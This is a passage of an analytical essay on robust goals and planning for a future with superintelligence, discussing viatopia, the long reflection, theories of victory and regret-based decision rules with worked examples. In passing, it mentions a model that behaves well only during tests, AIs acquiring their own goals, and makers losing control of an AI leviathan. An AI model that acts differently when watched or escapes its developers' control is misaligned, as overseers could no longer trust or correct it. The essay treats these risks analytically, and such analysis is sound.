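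4. Choose *shaping actions*, which make an assumption more likely to turn out the way the planners want.
5. Choose *hedging actions*, which prepare for its failure. To find them, planners imagine a world where the assumption has already failed and ask what they would wish they had done.

Dewar's later book *Assumption-Based Planning* illustrates the last two steps with a Friday dinner date and an unreliable car. Taking the car to a garage beforehand is a shaping action, and asking a neighbour whether you could borrow hers is a hedging action.

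This method requires only that an event be plausible, not that anyone give it a probability, so people whose dates for AGI are decades apart can still agree on a list of events. But a government can't afford to hedge against everything, and without probabilities the method can't show how much each hedge is worth.

The evidence that the method works is mostly anecdotal. Dewar recalls pointing out to a manufacturing company in late 2000, shortly before the market fell, that its plans assumed the boom would continue. He concedes that it is hard to count the surprises a method has prevented, and the 1993 report says that nothing done in the short term can prove a planning method's worth.

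Suppose a government plans to tax AI companies and use the money for a basic income that rises as machines take over jobs. The table shows how the method might apply to "automate all work" in this case. Its entries are only illustrative.

| Claim | What depends on it | Signpost of failure | Shaping action | Hedging action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machines can do all the work society depends on | The goal | Years after AI has taken over office work, robots still can't fix pipes or care for the sick | Pay for research on robots for these jobs | Keep training plumbers and nurses |
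| People can live well without paid work | The goal | People with secure incomes and no job stay unhappy | Support education and voluntary groups | Keep some paid jobs for those who want them |
| Most profits from AI go to companies the state can tax | The plan | Free models take most of the business | Negotiate tax treaties | Prepare a tax on land or spending |
| Machines take over gradually | The plan | Unemployment jumps within a single year | Tax automation to slow it down | Draft an emergency payment |

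If either claim in the bottom half is false, the government needs a new plan but has no reason to give up the goal. If machines can't do all the work, however, the goal can't be achieved. The first reply is therefore a good answer to a critic who says that nobody can know which companies will profit from AI, which is a weakness in the plan, but it doesn't answer someone who doubts that robots will ever do a nurse's job.

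The wording of the goal also affects which claims it depends on. Bostrom and colleagues note one exception to the idea that machines could replace all labour: customers may want some work because a human did it, as with handmade goods. A potter might therefore still have plenty of customers, which would contradict "nobody works" but is compatible with "nobody has to work".

In RAND's report, Dewar and his co-authors found their method less useful for tentative plans and for plans that ignore limits on resources, because such plans are less likely to reveal the assumptions that involve trade-offs. A vague goal can therefore seem to rest on few claims only because nobody has worked out what it involves. Working it out adds claims. In Dewar's example, a company responds to a cheaper competitor by rebuilding its factory in a novel way, and then depends on equipment deliveries and interest rates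 that were irrelevant to the original threat.

### Directions that assume superintelligence

Two proposals are designed to rest on few technical claims. One is the "vector field" of Bostrom and colleagues, which maps the emphasis a person now puts on equality to the emphasis she should put on it in a world with superintelligence. The mapping can add a fixed amount to her current emphasis, and it can also change what people should mean by equality. For example, if everyone becomes rich, differences in income may matter less and who controls the machines may matter more.

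Bostrom and colleagues sort the directions they find under four headings: efficiency, allocation, population and process. They present these directions as reasons to shift policy from wherever a person would otherwise want it, and don't argue for any one ethical theory. But they call the approach only "somewhat neutral" between views that are common among influential actors, and they exclude any direction that nobody would want everyone to follow. For example, if superintelligence gave two rivals stronger reasons to attack each other, "put more emphasis on attacking each other" would be a pattern in *f*, but Bostrom and colleagues wouldn't recommend it.

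The paper is neutral about values but assumes a great deal about technology. In its scenario, machines replace almost all human labour and may quickly build better versions of themselves, and economic growth speeds up, plausibly by several orders of magnitude. Bostrom and colleagues say that a reader who rejects these assumptions can treat the paper as an intellectual exercise. The vector field reduces the need for assumptions about values such as equality, but the objection is about the uncertainty of AI's course, so the vector field does not fully answer it.

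It can still help people who are unsure about superintelligence. Suppose a government must decide now how much to emphasize equality. Let *q* be the chance of superintelligence, and let the right emphasis be *X* + *c* if superintelligence comes and *X* if it doesn't. If the harm from a mistake grows with the square of its size, the best choice is the probability-weighted average, *X* + *qc*. A minister who puts *q* at 10% should shift the emphasis less than one who puts it at 90%, but in the same direction.

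This agreement disappears if different pathways call for changes in opposite directions. Suppose that without superintelligence the government should reduce its emphasis by *b*. The average is then *X* + *qc* − (1 − *q*)*b*, which is above *X* only if *q* > *b*/(*b* + *c*). With *c* = 4 and *b* = 1, the threshold is 20%. A directional goal rests on few technical claims when nearly every pathway calls for a change in the same direction, and somebody has to check this for each goal.

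The arrows also diverge on how fast to go, depending on a person's values. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that superintelligence might soon lead to technology that stops ageing. People who care a great deal about their own survival, or their family's, may therefore want AI to arrive while they are still alive. But because its arrival could be dangerous, someone who cares little about the distant part of her own life might prefer to put it off until she is close to death.

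### A waystation called viatopia

The other proposal comes from MacAskill. In an interview with the non-profit 80,000 Hours, he said that although he is a moral philosopher, he had "no clue" what a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings would look like. In January 2026 he proposed a goal for people in that position, which he calls *viatopia*. *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (MacAskill, 2026) describes it as a society that is well placed to reach one of the best possible futures, whichever that proves to be. He compares it to the education of a teenager who doesn't yet know what she wants to do with her life.

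His exact definition is numerical. Let *V** be the value of a "best feasible outcome", one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today. A society is a viatopia if

expected value of the society's future ≥ ½ × *V**

Suppose *V** is 100. A society with a 60% chance of a future worth 90 and a 40% chance of one worth nothing has an expected value of 54, so it qualifies. A society certain of a future worth 45 doesn't qualify, although many people would rather live there. MacAskill allows for different moral views, so people who don't think value can be measured in numbers could instead require a very high chance of a near-best future and a very low chance of an astronomically bad one. The first society would probably fail that test.

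Reaching half of *V** may also be harder than it sounds. Brobin (2026), in *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, reports that an earlier essay in MacAskill's work on the subject describes the best possible future as probably a very narrow target. If so, a free, rich and peaceful society could still be far below half of *V**, and a viatopia would have to be extremely good at finding that target.

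Nobody can apply the definition directly, because it uses the probabilities that a highly intelligent and well-informed observer would assign, and we have no such observer to consult. MacAskill therefore offers a provisional list of things that would help a society whatever it later decides to aim for. He takes the idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who used "primary goods" to mean things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill's *societal primary goods* include material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, gains from trade and very low risks of catastrophe. He adds conditions that help a society steer: keeping many futures possible, helping people reflect on their values, letting better arguments win, making decisions that reflect what people value, and keeping these arrangements stable.

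He prefers this to two alternatives. One is utopianism, in which people work out the ideal final society and try to reach it. He thinks utopianism has a terrible record, even apart from the atrocities committed in its name. Every generation has confidently described a perfect society that later generations found repellent, and he sees no reason to think ours would do better.

The other is *protopianism*, the futurist Kevin Kelly's name for solving the most urgent problems one at a time, much as Popper recommended. MacAskill sees a lot in its favour, but expects many enormous problems to arrive together during the transition to superintelligence. People will have to decide which to solve first, and they can't do that just by listing urgent problems. Working from such a list might even lead them to take quick gains at the expense of the long run.

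Readers of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum questioned both of his comparisons. David Mathers asked why people who are bad at describing utopia should be any better at describing viatopia. The comparison with a teenager suggests an answer, since parents who have no idea what career would suit their daughter can still be right that she should learn to read. But parents know this from watching many children grow up, and nobody has watched a society go through the arrival of superintelligence. Mathers's question is therefore a stronger objection to the unfamiliar items on the list, such as how a society should deliberate with AI advisers, than to avoiding war.

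A commenter, Simon, asked when protopians and viatopians would act differently, since both want wealth and safety. They would probably differ when a quick solution is hard to undo. Suppose a court system has a ten-year backlog, and a company offers to clear it with AI judges if the state closes its law schools. A protopian might accept because the backlog is the urgent problem, while a viatopian would worry that nobody could take the courts back.

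Simon also suggested that competitive markets, together with taxes on harmful side effects, might be all the viatopia we need. The philosopher Toby Ord answered that economic theory supports only a much weaker claim. A market without failures reaches a point where nobody can gain unless someone else loses, but at that point one person could have everything while billions are miserable. To reach the best outcome, a government may first have to redistribute wealth on a huge scale. Simon agreed that redistribution was essential, so this candidate for viatopia also needs a state that can tax the owners of superintelligence.

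Mathers noticed that the essay doesn't mention the concentration of power or wealth. Charbel Raphael responded to the idea with six principles that he wants every organisation building superintelligence to sign, including spreading power and sharing abundance. MacAskill seems to agree about power. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he described a broad goal that developers might give AI systems, in which power is widely distributed, AIs are not in charge and people can still reflect.

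That suggestion turns part of viatopia into an instruction for engineers, and it depends on a technical claim. MacAskill argues that an AI trained to have no goals may pick one up anyway, since it learns from text by people who had goals, and that a broad, harmless goal might keep out a worse one. The opposing argument is that an AI without any vision of the good has no reason to seek power, and that if it ever did pursue a goal, its developers would know at once that something had gone wrong. MacAskill calls this an empirical question.

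His other essays since January have also moved towards particular institutions. Forethought's author page, *William MacAskill*, lists pieces from that month on an international project to develop AGI, a global convention to govern a period of explosive AI progress and, with Rose Hadshar, AGI and world government. In March he and Tom Davidson wrote about the character AI systems should have. This work is closer to advice that a government or company could follow, but it depends on more claims. For instance, an international AGI project is of little use if AGI turns out to be so cheap to develop that anyone can do it outside the project.

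### What does waiting cost?

Viatopia generalises the *long reflection*, an older idea that MacAskill and Ord had promoted. After making itself safe from catastrophe, humanity would spend this period working out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible with the universe's resources. The proposed lengths collected in the forum entry *Long reflection* range from centuries to millions of years.

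*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* lists two claims behind all such proposals that have already come up: learning more is worth the delay, and the institutions that keep options open won't become permanent themselves. The first depends heavily on how long the delay lasts. Let *p*₀ be the chance that people would choose a good future if they had to decide now, and *p*₁ the chance after they have reflected. Each year of reflection carries a risk *h* that a catastrophe or a seizure of power will end it for good. If only a good future has any value, waiting *T* years is worthwhile when

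*p*₁ × (1 − *h*)ᵀ > *p*₀

Suppose reflection would double the chance of choosing well, from 30% to 60%. Waiting is then worthwhile if the reflection has at least a 50% chance of lasting to the end.

| Length of the reflection | Highest yearly risk that makes it worthwhile |
| --- | --- |
| 5 years | 12.9% |
| 50 years | 1.4% |
| 1,000 years | 0.07% |
| 10,000 years | 0.007% |

Reflecting for a few years could be worthwhile even in quite a dangerous world, while reflecting for ten thousand years requires almost perfect safety. This simple model also omits what people alive today lose by waiting, such as treatments that arrive too late for them.

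MacAskill now thinks it unwise to assume that the reflection must be long, because superintelligence could do an enormous amount of thinking quickly. *For A Deep Reflection* makes the same point and reports that Ord never meant the idea as an exact proposal. But others doubt that faster thinking would shorten the reflection much. Stefan Torges writes in the subtitle of *How long is the long reflection?*, a November 2026 essay for Forethought's newsletter, that "AI can speed up learning, but it cannot speed up becoming". *The Long (Self-)Correction* argues that people have many flaws besides a lack of time to think, and that correcting them will take a long time and may fail.

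Wei Dai, commenting on MacAskill's essay, doubts that more reflection would lead in the right direction. People strongly disagree about which arguments are better, so they can't just set up a process in which the better ones win. He thinks most people lack the ability or the philosophical tradition to reflect well on their values, and that AI may well make this worse. Reflecting well would, in his view, take a breakthrough in understanding how to do philosophy that was convincing enough for everyone to accept. If he is right, *p*₁ may be hardly larger than *p*₀, in which case almost no delay is worthwhile for the sake of learning.

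The short reflection therefore depends on technical claims that the long one doesn't require. It works only if AI that is good at moral philosophy and that people can trust arrives before anyone makes the irreversible decisions.

### Can people keep their options open?

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people can't put off changes that are hard to reverse, at least not for long. Hanson (2021) attacked the proposal for a long reflection in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea*, and *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* reproduces some of his argument. He argues that many small choices by different people, all in the same direction, add up within a few decades to changes that would be extremely hard to reverse. Nobody decides on such a change, so there is no single decision to postpone. Hanson argues that preventing it for centuries would take much stronger and more intrusive coordination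 than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic.

Such coordination would itself be hard to undo. MacAskill's list includes two aims that are in tension: keeping a wide variety of futures possible, and making viatopian arrangements stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them. Suppose the world sets up a council with the power to veto anything irreversible. A country that wants to launch self-replicating spacecraft will ignore the council unless it is strong enough to stop the launch, but a council that strong may also be able to stop anyone who wants to abolish it.

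An expiry date might help. If the council's powers lapse every twenty years unless most countries renew them, later generations get regular chances to end the council. But its members will want to keep their powers, and by then they will have controlled the world's most important technology for twenty years.

*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* raises a related difficulty. The long reflection should begin once the risk of extinction is very low, but getting the risk that low probably means making large, irreversible decisions about world government, AI and the settlement of space. People were supposed to reflect before making those decisions.

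Neither problem rules out a more modest version. A society can avoid closing some important options for trivial reasons, even though it can't keep every option open. It would still have to say which options matter most, and that requires some view about good futures.

It also matters who chooses. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a critique of an earlier book by MacAskill, disputes his claim that societies are malleable early on and rigid later. It also objects that he and his movement have claimed the authority to legislate for humanity without anyone's consent. This complaint applies less to viatopia than to a utopia, because viatopia leaves the final choice to other people. But someone has to design the process for choosing, and the design could easily favour some answers.

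### Speed up or slow down?

MacAskill's best example against protopianism is the question of whether to speed AI up, to cure diseases and create abundance as soon as possible, or slow it down, to gain time for wisdom and security. He says protopianism alone can't settle it. Viatopia doesn't obviously settle it either, because his list includes considerations on both sides and doesn't weight them. Abundance and scientific capability are reasons to speed up, while low risk, coordination and careful reflection are mostly reasons to go slowly.

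The numerical definition implies that people should do whatever raises the expected value of the future more. But to find out what that is, they need to know how dangerous fast development would be, how much they would learn from a delay, and what rivals would do in the meantime. Deep uncertainty about these questions is what made the objection plausible.

Some evidence favours a slower transition. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage?* argues that it would give institutions more warning of problems and make them more likely to have trustworthy AI to help solve them. If AGI came in 2035 or 2045 instead of 2027, the world would also have eight to eighteen more years of progress in fields such as philosophy and the design of institutions. But this doesn't show that any government could delay AGI, or that it could do so without creating a dangerous concentration of power.

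Tristan Katz, another commenter, thinks MacAskill should have been more explicit. Katz argues that if the transition is as big as the evolution of our species and takes only years, it must carry immense risks, so the priority is to delay it. He compares a cheerful vision of life after superintelligence to a vision of a good nuclear future published just before the invention of the bomb. Jonas Hallgren replied that this depends on whether anyone can stop or slow the technology. He added that people find it easier to act when they are given something specific to do than when they are told not to do something.

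Katz's recommendation is much clearer than MacAskill's because Katz has committed himself to a claim about risk. Viatopia does improve the question, since people who use it count the loss of future choices against haste and the loss of abundance against delay. But two people who completely accept viatopia could still vote on opposite sides.

### Destinations and processes

*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* distinguishes visions that specify a destination from those that specify a "generator", meaning conditions or a process that should lead to good outcomes without settling what they are. Viatopia is a generator vision, and so is the vision of many communities that people are free to leave, which goes back to the philosopher Robert Nozick. According to the post, generator visions generally hedge against the possibility that we don't yet know what to aim for.

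It is tempting to conclude that process visions also rest on fewer technical claims, but some of them rest on a great many.

| Vision | What people fix in advance | What has to be true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Humans keep a limited part of the universe under a deal with far more powerful AIs | The destination | Humans have something to bargain with, or the AIs have their own reasons to be generous |
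| Future minds no longer suffer, because biotechnology has replaced pain with degrees of well-being | The destination | Biologists can redesign the pathways that produce pain without losing what pain is useful for |
| AI works out what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, and then helps to bring it about | The process | AI can extrapolate people's wishes without distorting them, and people can detect when it fails |
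| Morally reflective AIs make most of the important decisions | The process | Developers can align such AIs with good values, and can test that they have done so |

The vision of a world without suffering, which comes mainly from the philosopher David Pearce, describes a very specific outcome but depends more on biology than on any particular kind of AI. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to extrapolate people's wishes leaves the outcome open but needs AI that understands people better than they understand themselves. He said explicitly that the proposal might be wrong and wanted safeguards, such as a final judge with a veto, which people would also have to build correctly.

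The last row comes from Bentham's Bulldog (2026). *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* argues that building AIs that change their priorities in response to moral arguments would be much better than locking in today's values. The proposal applies only once the AIs are aligned, coherent and well tested. Both the "mirage" camp and people who share Christiano's fears have reason to doubt that developers will meet this condition in time.

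Leaving the destination open, like the vector field, protects people if they are wrong about what is good, but not if they are wrong about machines. Protecting against the second mistake requires a process that works with whatever AI is developed. Familiar processes such as elections, courts and the right to leave come closest, but even they work only if nobody becomes powerful enough to ignore them.

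### The price of assuming little

A goal assumes little if it fits many pathways, and it guides people well if it rules out many of the things they might do. Usually, the more pathways a goal fits, the fewer actions it rules out. "Make the future good" fits every pathway and rules out almost nothing. "Pay a basic income out of a tax on AI companies by 2035" gives a minister a specific law to draft, but it is useless if free models take all of those companies' business. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off in their own directions, which they say will take further work to turn into concrete policies.

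This could undermine the first reply, which answers premise 3 of the objection by making the goal depend on less of the pathway. If the goal depends on too little of it, the goal no longer helps anyone decide what to do, and premise 1 then counts against it.

However, a goal can assume little and still guide people when one action beats the alternatives on almost every pathway. In the earlier example of a minister deciding on a basic income, the same decision was right for any chance of full automation above 12.5%, so a fairly weak claim was enough to support a definite policy.

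*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* proposes one such goal, which is to build tools that help people reason, forecast, negotiate and keep agreements. These would be useful in nearly every vision it surveys. Diverse communities need them to live side by side, a society at a waystation needs them to reflect, and even people bargaining with far more powerful AIs would negotiate better with them. Someone could start building them this year without deciding which vision is right. The goal still rests on the technical claims that such tools will work and that they won't mainly help whoever is already powerful. But people can test these claims on a small scale with today's AI, in a trade dispute or a town meeting.

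The effects of many worthwhile policies depend on how AI develops. A minister can include these policies in her plan without making them part of her goal. If her tax on AI companies fails because nobody can find the profits, that doesn't show that sharing the gains from AI was a bad idea. But she can still pursue that goal only if there is another way to share them.

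## Do several routes to a goal make it more secure?

If a minister's tax on AI companies fails, she could still share the gains from AI in other ways. The state could buy stock in the companies early and pay the dividends to everyone, or help people use free models so that they gain from AI directly. Supporters of positive goals think having several routes makes up for much of what we don't know about AI's course, because the minister doesn't have to predict which route will work as long as at least one probably will.

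### The arithmetic of several routes

Suppose each of the three routes has a 30% chance of working. If they are independent, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66

So the goal is more than twice as likely to succeed as any single route. But all three routes may need the same thing. If one company gets so far ahead that no government can make it obey the law, it can refuse to pay the tax or the dividends, and it can probably force free models out of use. Suppose there is a 50% chance of avoiding this, and each route then has a 60% chance of working. Each route still has a 30% chance overall, because 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, but the chance that at least one works is now

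0.5 × (1 − 0.4³) ≈ 0.47

The table shows the chance that at least one route works. If the routes always succeed or fail together, that chance is 30%, the same as for a single route.

| How the routes are related | Two routes | Three routes | Ten routes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| They succeed or fail together | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| They share a condition, as in the example | 42% | 47% | 50% |
| They are independent | 51% | 66% | 97% |
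| They succeed in different circumstances as far as possible | 60% | 90% | 100% |

Two independent routes are better than any number of routes that share the condition, because the condition has only a 50% chance of being met. So what the routes have in common matters at least as much as how many there are.

This affects where the minister should put her effort. If she has three routes that share the condition, finding a fourth like them raises her chance of reaching the goal from 47% to 49%. If she instead raises the chance of the condition from 50% to 60%, her chance of reaching the goal rises to 56%.

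She should also look for routes that fail for different reasons. The tax fails if free models take most of the companies' business, but helping people use free models is then most likely to work. The tax and the shares, however, both depend on the same companies making a profit. Two of the routes to less unpleasant work can also fail together. If AI pushes office workers out of their jobs and they compete for cleaning work, unions lose bargaining power and employers no longer have to pay more for the worst jobs. A robot that can clean would still reduce the unpleasant work people have to do.

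In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue that nearly everything people hope to gain from AI depends on having a way to live alongside it while keeping meaningful agency, and that nobody can build one unless rival powers are stable enough to allow it. If they are right, a major war over AI could block all of the minister's routes at once.

So the minister still needs to know something about AI's course. If she has no idea how her three routes are related, the chance that at least one works could be anywhere from 30% to 90%. She can narrow that range by understanding why each route might fail, which is easier than predicting which one will succeed.

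### Theories of victory

Some people who work on AI risk use the military term *theory of victory* in AI governance to mean an *endgame* (the condition to reach) and a strategy for reaching it. The proposed endgame is *existential security*, in which the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI is negligible and stays that way. Like MacAskill's viatopia, existential security would leave people free to work out what a good life is, without defining one for them.

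An endgame should keep the risk negligible for a very long time, avoid a clearly undesirable future and leave humanity with options. The strategy should be plausible and set out what people should do. Hoping that AI runs into an unforeseen technical barrier is not such a strategy, because nobody can act on it. The whole theory should also work in every plausible scenario, however soon advanced AI comes and however hard it is to make safe.

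One suggested standard for "a very long time" is that an endgame should last for several hundred or several thousand years on average. The lower end of that range seems too weak. An arrangement that lasts 500 years on average, with a constant 0.2% chance of failing each year, has about an 18% chance of failing in its first century. For one that lasts 5,000 years on average, the chance is about 2%.

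Three candidate endgames fail for quite different reasons.

| Candidate | How it would keep people safe | What could defeat it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moratorium | Countries agree to stop developing AI beyond a set level | A country cheats, or better methods let people build dangerous AI on ordinary computers |
| AI leviathan | One well-controlled AI system, or an agency equipped with AI, stops everyone else from building dangerous AI | Its makers lose control of it, or build in a mistake that nobody can correct later |
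| Defensive acceleration | Developers speed up protective technologies so that defence stays ahead of attack | Attack turns out to be easier, or nobody can tell in advance which technologies favour defence |

The leviathan and defensive acceleration both need powerful AI that does what its developers intend. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that advanced AI may have its own goals, so using it to gain a decisive advantage could be a mistake from the start. The moratorium doesn't need trustworthy AI, but it does need rivals to cooperate on an unprecedented scale. Because its main weakness is political, adding it to a list that already contains the leviathan provides more security than adding another plan for using powerful AI.

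None of the candidates works in every scenario, so a robust theory of victory is likely to be a set of if-then rules. For example, if AI develops slowly and safety turns out to be easy, countries could develop defences together. If safety turns out to be extremely hard, they could try for a moratorium. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* describes how to test strategies against several plausible futures, built by combining features such as the speed of AI development and the difficulty of safety.

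With if-then rules, people need to recognise which situation they are in rather than predict it. Suppose making AI safe is equally likely to be easy or hard, and each case has a strategy that succeeds 60% of the time in that case and 10% of the time in the other. Someone who commits to either strategy now has a 35% chance of success. If she waits and always recognises which case she is in, her chance rises to 60%. If she recognises it correctly four times out of five, her chance is 50%.

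Diagnosis is usually easier than forecasting because people do it later, with more evidence, but it has to come early enough to act on. Countries can't negotiate a moratorium in a month, and a model that behaves well only during tests could make safety look easier than it is. If-then rules weaken premise 3 of the objection, which requires a good prediction of the pathway, but they depend on how reliable the signs are that people use to choose which rule to apply.

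### What helps on nearly every route?

People who can't yet choose a route can look for actions that help on most routes. In *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues compare nine views of how to get safely to a world with powerful AI. The views differ on how much governments should be involved, how centralised AI development should be and how the great powers should treat each other. The report rates each view on its feasibility and on how well it would deal with AI takeover, wars over AI and the concentration of power.

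Some policy objectives, such as better cybersecurity at AI developers, are desirable in almost all of the nine visions. Thieves who copied a powerful model could break a moratorium, wipe out a country's lead or make the model available to terrorists. A larger American lead over China is a much less robust objective, because it looks less valuable in visions that try to preserve a balance of power. Delaney and colleagues trace such disagreements to "cruxes", such as how fast AI will progress and how much it will change geopolitics, but people who disagree about these can still agree on better cybersecurity.

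The tools for reasoning and coordination that *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* recommends are the closest equivalent among visions of a good future. The post treats the visions as ingredients that people can combine, which suggests many routes. But a single group with overwhelming power could defeat at least two of the visions. The one in which abundance encourages cooperation assumes that nobody becomes powerful enough to impose outcomes on everyone else, and the one with communities that people are free to leave assumes much the same.

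Many of these widely useful actions improve a shared condition. In the earlier arithmetic, securing AI developers is more like raising the 50% than adding a fourth route. This makes such actions attractive, but also insufficient to achieve the goal by themselves. For example, a country with perfectly secure AI companies could still let a few people keep all the gains.

The European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG) looked for a set of robust policies. Its staff described five AI futures: a plateau, dominance by a few companies, an arms race, international diplomacy, and a takeoff in which AI automates its own development. Evaluators rated more than forty policies for urgency, political tractability, difficulty and performance across the futures, and each picked a top ten. CFG's *AI Preparedness* recommends the twenty policies that did best. They include hiring AI experts into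 government at close to industry pay, using AI to defend critical infrastructure, and protecting tax revenue in case AI displaces workers. Protecting tax revenue would also help the minister share the gains from AI.

However, CFG warns against picking only some of the twenty recommendations, which may leave Europe with fragments that can't compete. For example, a proposed European research centre needs computing power that another recommendation would supply. CFG also says that six of the policies are prerequisites for the rest. If each of the six had an independent 80% chance of going ahead, there would be only a 26% chance of all six going ahead. CFG rates one of them, a unified capital market, as politically difficult, so it may be unlikely to happen even if it would work well in every AI future.

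Whether a measure is "useful in almost all scenarios" also depends on which scenarios the planners chose. The US emergency agency FEMA once planned around fifteen national scenarios, twelve of which were about terrorism. A measure that helped only against terrorism would have looked useful in 80% of them. Similarly, all nine visions in the institute's report are about a world with powerful AI. Someone in the "mirage" camp could accept every comparison in the report and still doubt that any of the visions matters.

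### Choosing without probabilities

Governments usually prepare for what seems likely, and this can go badly wrong. According to Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, an influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020. The government was right to expect a pandemic, but it prepared for influenza and didn't anticipate that people without symptoms could spread a disease, as they did with COVID-19.

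*Robust decision making* starts from the available strategies instead of a forecast. Analysts test each strategy against hundreds of plausible futures to find out where it fails and how to improve it (Mengesha, 2026, *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*). *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) describes the aim as improving decisions rather than predictions.

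Analysts can compare strategies by their *regret*, which is how far a strategy's result falls short of the best result anyone could have achieved in a given future. Here are invented scores for four policies on three AI pathways. If AI stalls, it brings little new wealth, so even the best score on that pathway is low.

| Policy | AI stalls | Machines take over gradually | Machines take over fast | Largest regret |
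| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subsidise jobs | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Ban the automation of jobs | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Pay a full basic income now | 0 | 8 | 10 | 5 |
| Make a small payment that can grow | 3 | 7 | 7 | 3 |

The best scores on the three pathways are 5, 8 and 10. The small payment falls short of them by 2, 1 and 3, so its largest regret is 3. Minimising the largest regret therefore means choosing the small payment, even though it isn't the best policy on any pathway.

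Another rule, *max-min*, selects the policy whose worst score is highest. Here it selects the ban, which never scores below 4 but gives up most of AI's benefits on the other two pathways. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), which compares such rules for climate policy, finds that max-min is often too conservative.

A regret table also shows what to fix. The small payment does worst, relative to the alternatives, if machines take over fast. Suppose the minister adds a law that raises the payment automatically when unemployment jumps, and the plan's score on that pathway rises from 7 to 9. Its largest regret is then 2, and she has improved the plan without deciding how likely any pathway is.

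The robust policy here is a compromise between the extremes, but that isn't always the case. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) uses several economic models of climate change without assigning them probabilities, and finds that guarding against errors in the models calls for cutting emissions faster.

But adding an option nobody wants can, oddly, change which policy minimises regret. Suppose someone proposes to spend the welfare budget on shares in AI companies, which would score 0 on the first two pathways and 14 on the last. The best score on the last pathway is now 14, so the original small payment's largest regret is 7, while the full basic income's is still 5. The rule now selects the basic income, even though nothing about the two leading policies has changed.

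The rule also ignores evidence about which pathway is likely. In the original table, suppose the minister gives the last two pathways equal chances. The small payment then has a higher average score than the full basic income only if AI has more than a 40% chance of stalling. If she has good reason to think the chance is 10%, choosing the payment because it has the lowest regret would mean accepting a lower average score for the sake of caution. The rule makes most sense when people can't agree even roughly on the probabilities.

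### A trial with AI crises

In August 2026, Mengesha and colleagues published one of the first attempts to apply robust decision making to AI. They looked at four threats: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks. For each threat, they combined three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intended the harm, to get eight kinds of scenario. They rated what a government would need to be able to do in each.

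They applied several decision rules to the ratings. The "no-regret" rule counts the scenarios in which a capability would help without causing serious harm elsewhere. Under this rule and most of the others, the leading capabilities were mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries. If that result holds up, a government could start on these before deciding how much risk to accept.

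But the ranking changed when they counted only capabilities that would decisively stop a crisis. Mobilising institutions then met the standard in 4% of scenarios, while the power to contain an AI system already in use ranked first, at 32%. So an action that helps a little in almost every scenario can be less valuable than one that decisively stops a crisis in only a few.

The trial also found that some responses depend on nearly every capability working. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 rated capabilities had no substitute. If each of those 12 had an independent 90% chance of working, all of them would work only about 28% of the time. A government could therefore have several routes on paper, each of which would fail if any one of its many essential parts failed.

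This is a small pilot. The researchers did the rating themselves, covered 13 of 65 capabilities and rated each at most twice, and they treat the ranking as tentative. The pilot also concerns crises, not positive objectives, though the method doesn't require that. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* notes that computer modelling of many possible futures still seems to be missing from AI governance. Researchers in that field have so far mostly used judgement to compare short lists of scenarios.

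### Changing course on the way

The minister may not have to commit permanently to one policy. In *adaptive policy pathways*, planners set out a sequence of measures, decide which signs would show that the current one is about to fail, and prepare the next one. Dutch flood planning is the standard example.

Suppose a coastal town's walls can cope with a further 60 centimetres of sea-level rise, and a new barrier would take 20 years to build. Nobody agrees on how high the sea will be in 2080. But the town can still decide to start building once the sea has risen by a certain amount:

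*x* = *L* − *v* × *T*

Here *L* is the most the walls can withstand, *v* is how fast the sea is rising and *T* is how long the barrier takes to build. If the sea rises by 1 centimetre a year, the town should start building the barrier at 60 − 1 × 20 = 40 centimetres. If it rises by 2 centimetres a year, the town should start at 20 centimetres.

A government could plan a basic income in the same way. Say the present welfare system can cope until machines do 30% of today's paid work, and a new scheme takes four years to set up. If the machines' share grows by 2 percentage points a year, the government should start when that share reaches 22%. At 5 points a year, it should start at 10%, and at 8 points a year, it would have had to start before machines did any of the work.

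A plan like this depends on what machines have done, so people don't have to agree on a date for AGI. But they would have to agree on roughly how fast the share could grow, which is harder for AI than for the sea, since even METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic had recently been improving its models was very uncertain.

A minister who can't improve her forecast may be able to make up for some of this ignorance by preparing early, which shortens *T*. If the government drafts the law and sets up the payment accounts now, the scheme might take one year instead of four. If the share rises by 5 points a year, the government could then wait until it reached 25%.

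AI is also unlike the sea because companies can react to the plan. If a new tax applies once machines do 25% of the work, employers have a reason to report 24%. People may also dispute where the threshold should be or whether society has crossed it. Mengesha cites experiments modeled on climate negotiations, in which players had to contribute enough money to avert a disaster. Cooperation collapsed when they didn't know how much was enough, even among players who wanted to cooperate. He proposes a public registry where AI companies, governments and others would state in advance how they would respond to specified scenarios. They might also put up bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act. This would give each of them a better idea of what the others will do, though the bonds would require an authority strong enough to take a powerful company's money.

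### When routes get in each other's way

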